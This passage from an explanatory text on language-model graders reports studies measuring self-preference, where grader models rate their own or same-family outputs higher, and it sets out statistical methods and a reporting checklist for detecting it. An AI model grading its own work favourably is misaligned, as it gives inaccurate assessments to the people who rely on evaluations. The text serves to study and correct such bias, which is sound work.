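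The raw gap between a grader's ratings of its own selections and its ratings of others' selections ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B. Using a regression that adjusted for leniency and the quality of the selections, and assumed the same self-preference for every grader, Chae and colleagues estimated an average self-preference of 0.181, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.23. When they let self-preference vary by grader, the average stayed at 0.181, but the interval widened to −0.08 to 0.44.

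The wider interval comes almost entirely from differences between graders, whose standard deviation was 0.41 (up to 0.63 on single criteria). With ten graders, the standard error of the average is about 0.41 / √10 = 0.13, which gives a margin of ±0.25. The study already had 9,000 evaluations, and collecting more from the same ten graders would hardly narrow the interval.

We can't use these figures to predict an eleventh grader's self-preference with much precision. If self-preferences follow a normal distribution, the 95% range for a new grader runs from about −0.8 to +1.2 points, and about a third of graders would underrate their own selections. With only three graders, even the standard deviation is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from half to six times the estimate. The calculation also assumes that graders are random draws, but researchers choose well-known models that may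 share training data. A study with two or three graders should therefore report each one's interaction and not generalize to graders it didn't test.

Some of the 0.181 is probably not favouritism. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 each used two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion, and without these two graders the average was 0.003. If a grader gives nearly everything a 6, including its own selections, and other graders rate those selections poorly, the 6 counts as self-preference in the regression.

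In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labeled selections for the graders as either "your own selection" or from "another language model", regardless of the true source. The "own" label raised ratings by 0.43 points on average, while the true source made no significant difference. The label's effect does hold when the graders are treated as a random sample, with an interval of about 0.31 to 0.55 points. All ten graders moved in the same direction, by 0.19 to 0.65 points. Reports should therefore state whether the prompt revealed who wrote an output.

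### Two benchmarks that checked for favouritism

Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, tested how 25 models respond to people in a mental-health crisis. Three graders decided by majority vote whether each reply met criteria written by clinicians. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the graders, seemed to favour itself, so Rein and colleagues separated its leniency from its interaction with its own model:

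| Grader | Leniency | Interaction with its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.016 | +0.012 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.075 | −0.009 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.059 | −0.004 |

These figures imply that Maverick scored its own replies about 0.10 higher than the other two graders did, but it also scored the average model about 0.11 higher. It ranked itself last of the 25 models. The largest interaction in the matrix was 0.058, between a grader and a model other than itself. A check limited to graders' own models would have missed it, which is another reason to publish every cell.

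Rein and colleagues then rescored each model without the grader from its own developer. Removing a grader lowers every score, because the two that remain form a majority only if they agree. The scores of 14 models unrelated to any grader fell by 0.076 without Maverick, 0.061 without Claude and 0.023 without Gemini. The top model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, fell by 0.069 without Maverick, also from Meta. This is slightly less than the unrelated models' fall without Maverick, so there is no sign of favouritism. Comparing Muse Spark's fall with the average over the three removals, 0.053, would have wrongly suggested a small bias in its favour.

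Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, had the opposite experience. Their benchmark measures how often models respond unacceptably to 500 prompts that involve risks to children. The failure rates from each grader showed no strong pattern of self-preference. They then fitted a logistic regression to 7,489 decisions by single graders:

log-odds of "unacceptable" = constant + grader's strictness + model's failure tendency + β × (1 if grader and model are from the same family).

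The estimate of β was −0.350. If an unrelated grader has a 30% chance of rejecting a response, a grader from the same family as the evaluated model has about a 23% chance. If the unrelated grader's chance is 5%, the same-family grader's chance falls only to 3.6%. The raw failure rates hid this effect because they mix favouritism with grader strictness and real differences between models.

The reported p-value (2 × 10⁻⁹) overstates the certainty because the regression treats all the decisions as independent, even though three graders judged each response. With three graders and five models, only three of the 15 pairings are same-family. A single coefficient can't show whether all three graders favour their own model or just one does. *DistressBench* gives an interaction for each grader, which is more informative, while *CAREBench* uses individual decisions, which suits yes-or-no data better.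 A good report would estimate an interaction for each grader from individual decisions and compute the intervals by resampling prompts.

### Many-facet Rasch analysis

Many-facet Rasch analysis, a method from educational testing, separates quality, severity and the difficulty of each criterion in one model. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied it to SummEval, the benchmark of summaries. Seventeen open models with at most 14 billion parameters rated 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Three experts and five crowdworkers had already rated the same summaries. When grader r rates summary i on criterion d,

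ln(P(score = c + 1) / P(score = c)) = θᵢ − ρᵣ − δ_d − τ_c.

Here θ is the summary's quality, ρ the grader's severity, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and τ the difficulty of moving from score c to c + 1. Suppose θ is 1.0, δ is 0.2 and τ is 0.8 for the step from 4 to 5. If the grader's severity is 0.5, the log-odds of a 5 rather than a 4 are −0.5, so a 5 is 0.61 times as likely as a 4. If the severity is −0.5, a 5 is 1.65 times as likely.

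The equation has no interaction term, so any interaction ends up in the residuals, the differences between the actual ratings and those the equation predicts. To look for favouritism, a researcher can average the residuals for each pairing of grader and evaluated model, or add a term for each pairing to the equation. The method also produces two fit statistics for each grader, infit and outfit, which compare the size of its residuals with the size expected under the equation. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and Cong and colleagues flagged graders outside 0.5 to 1.5. High values indicate erratic ratings, and low values indicate ratings that vary less than expected.

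The models' and humans' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37. The average sizes of their residuals for the same summary and criterion correlated at 0.15, so the cases that were hard to rate consistently were mostly different for models and people. If a case counts as hard when its residual is larger than the overall median, 74.7% of the cases for the consistency criterion were hard for the models and 50.8% were hard for people. For coherence, 34.8% were hard for the models and 57.3% for people. Correcting for a grader's overall severity can't fix a weakness limited to one criterion, so reports should also give results by criterion.

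The low correlation probably overstates the difference between models and people. Each human figure is an average of only eight residuals, and noise in these averages weakens any correlation. The graders were also small, and larger ones may do poorly on different cases.

### When a panel of graders helps

Averaging several graders' scores reduces the effect of any one grader's favouritism, as long as the others don't share it. If errors have an average correlation r, a panel of k graders is worth about

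k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine graders on 1,000 labelled items, which makes the panel worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth only 1 / 0.391 = 2.56. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

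Averaging works better on interactions that differ between graders. Anand had nine graders score 42 combinations of model and prompt, and split the variance of the scores into its sources. The error variance of a model's average score is

V(model × item) / items + V(model × grader) / graders + other noise / (items × graders).

The middle term is the only one that doesn't shrink as the number of items grows. With one grader and unlimited items, the smallest detectable difference between two models would still be 0.40 to 1.09 points on a five-point range, depending on the benchmark. The median improvement that Anand recovered from published papers was 0.28 points.

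Those limits depend on which graders are on the panel, which included a deliberately weak grader and an outdated one. On MT-Bench, the highest reliability that one grader could reach with unlimited items was 0.600 when estimated from all nine graders and 0.798 when estimated from the six current ones. Having graders compare pairs of answers instead of scoring each one made a larger difference. It nearly eliminated the interaction and raised the limit to 0.986. But a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so every pair needs grading in both orders.

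Anand found that graders from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as graders from the same family, but that mixing families didn't reduce the number of graders needed for a reliable ranking. Mixing developers is still sensible, because graders from one family may agree so well because they make the same mistakes.

Weighting a panel's scores can also let one grader decide most verdicts. The *CAREBench* panel scored each response from 1 to 5, calculated 0.05 × Gemini 3.1 Pro + 0.25 × GPT-5.4 + 0.70 × Claude Opus 4.6, and called a response unacceptable at 1.7 or above. A 2 from Opus is enough to reach 1.7 even if both other graders give a 1. If Opus gives a 1, the response is unacceptable only when GPT-5.4 gives at least a 4, or a 3 along with a 5 from Gemini. Opus therefore decides nearly every case, including those about its own responses. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose these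 weights because they matched human labels best. When they tried equal weights and panels without Opus, Opus still had a relatively low failure rate and GPT-5.4 a relatively high one.

Changing the panel of graders can shift scores while barely affecting ranks. Rein and colleagues rescored all 25 models with three different graders. The new ranks had a 0.996 correlation with the original ones, but scores were 0.045 lower on average, and the median model's score fell from 0.714 to 0.666. With a pass mark of 0.70, that model would pass under the original panel and fail under the new one. Anyone using such scores for pass-or-fail decisions should fix the panel in advance and check it against gold labels near the pass mark.

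### A reporting checklist

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) proposes documenting an evaluation with 45 questions on five cards, which cover its context, criteria, prototyping, pipeline and validation. The answers record the model version and access date, whether a single grader or a panel gave the scores, how the final score was calculated, and whether the report includes non-aggregated results. None of the questions specifically addresses grader-by-model interactions or control conditions, so the checklist below adds them.

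| Entry | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The statement of construct, use and population |
| Configuration | Each evaluator's exact version, access dates, prompt, settings, and rule for unreadable replies |
| Tuning | The models, prompts and weights tried, with their results |
| Panel | Members, weights, voting rule, and results with each member removed |
| Matrix | Every evaluator's score for every model, with item counts |
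| Decomposition | Leniency, standing and interactions, with the scale stated |
| Uncertainty | Intervals from resampled items, and whether grader effects are fixed or random |
| Rankings | The order under each evaluator, and without same-family cells |
| Gold labels | Error rates for each pairing of grader and evaluated model |
| Controls | Each evaluator's accuracy with and without the evidence |
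| Stability | Verdicts that change on rerunning, rewording the prompt or swapping the answers |
| Records | Every verdict, so that others can recalculate the results |

The matrix and the control results belong in the same table, with one column for each evaluator. For an answerer, the control rows would hold its question-only and specification-only scores. Here is the table for Graders A and B, with invented results for the checks:

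| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for Model X (400 items) | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Score for Model Y (400 items) | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| X minus Y, 95% interval | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.07 to 0.01 |
| Leniency | +0.0425 | −0.0425 |
| Interaction with Model X | +0.0325 | −0.0325 |
| Correct answers rejected (X, Y) | 1%, 3% | 6%, 4% |
| Wrong answers accepted (X, Y) | 40%, 7% | 3%, 3% |
| Accuracy with the reference answer | 91% | 96% |
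| Accuracy without the reference answer | 88% | 71% |

The lower rows, unlike the scores alone, show which grader to trust. Grader A accepts 40% of Model X's wrong answers and is almost as accurate without the reference answer, so it probably relies on its own knowledge and shares some of Model X's mistakes. When each score is corrected using that grader's error rates on that model, both graders give about 0.68 for Model X and 0.70 for Model Y, so the interaction and Model X's lead both disappear.
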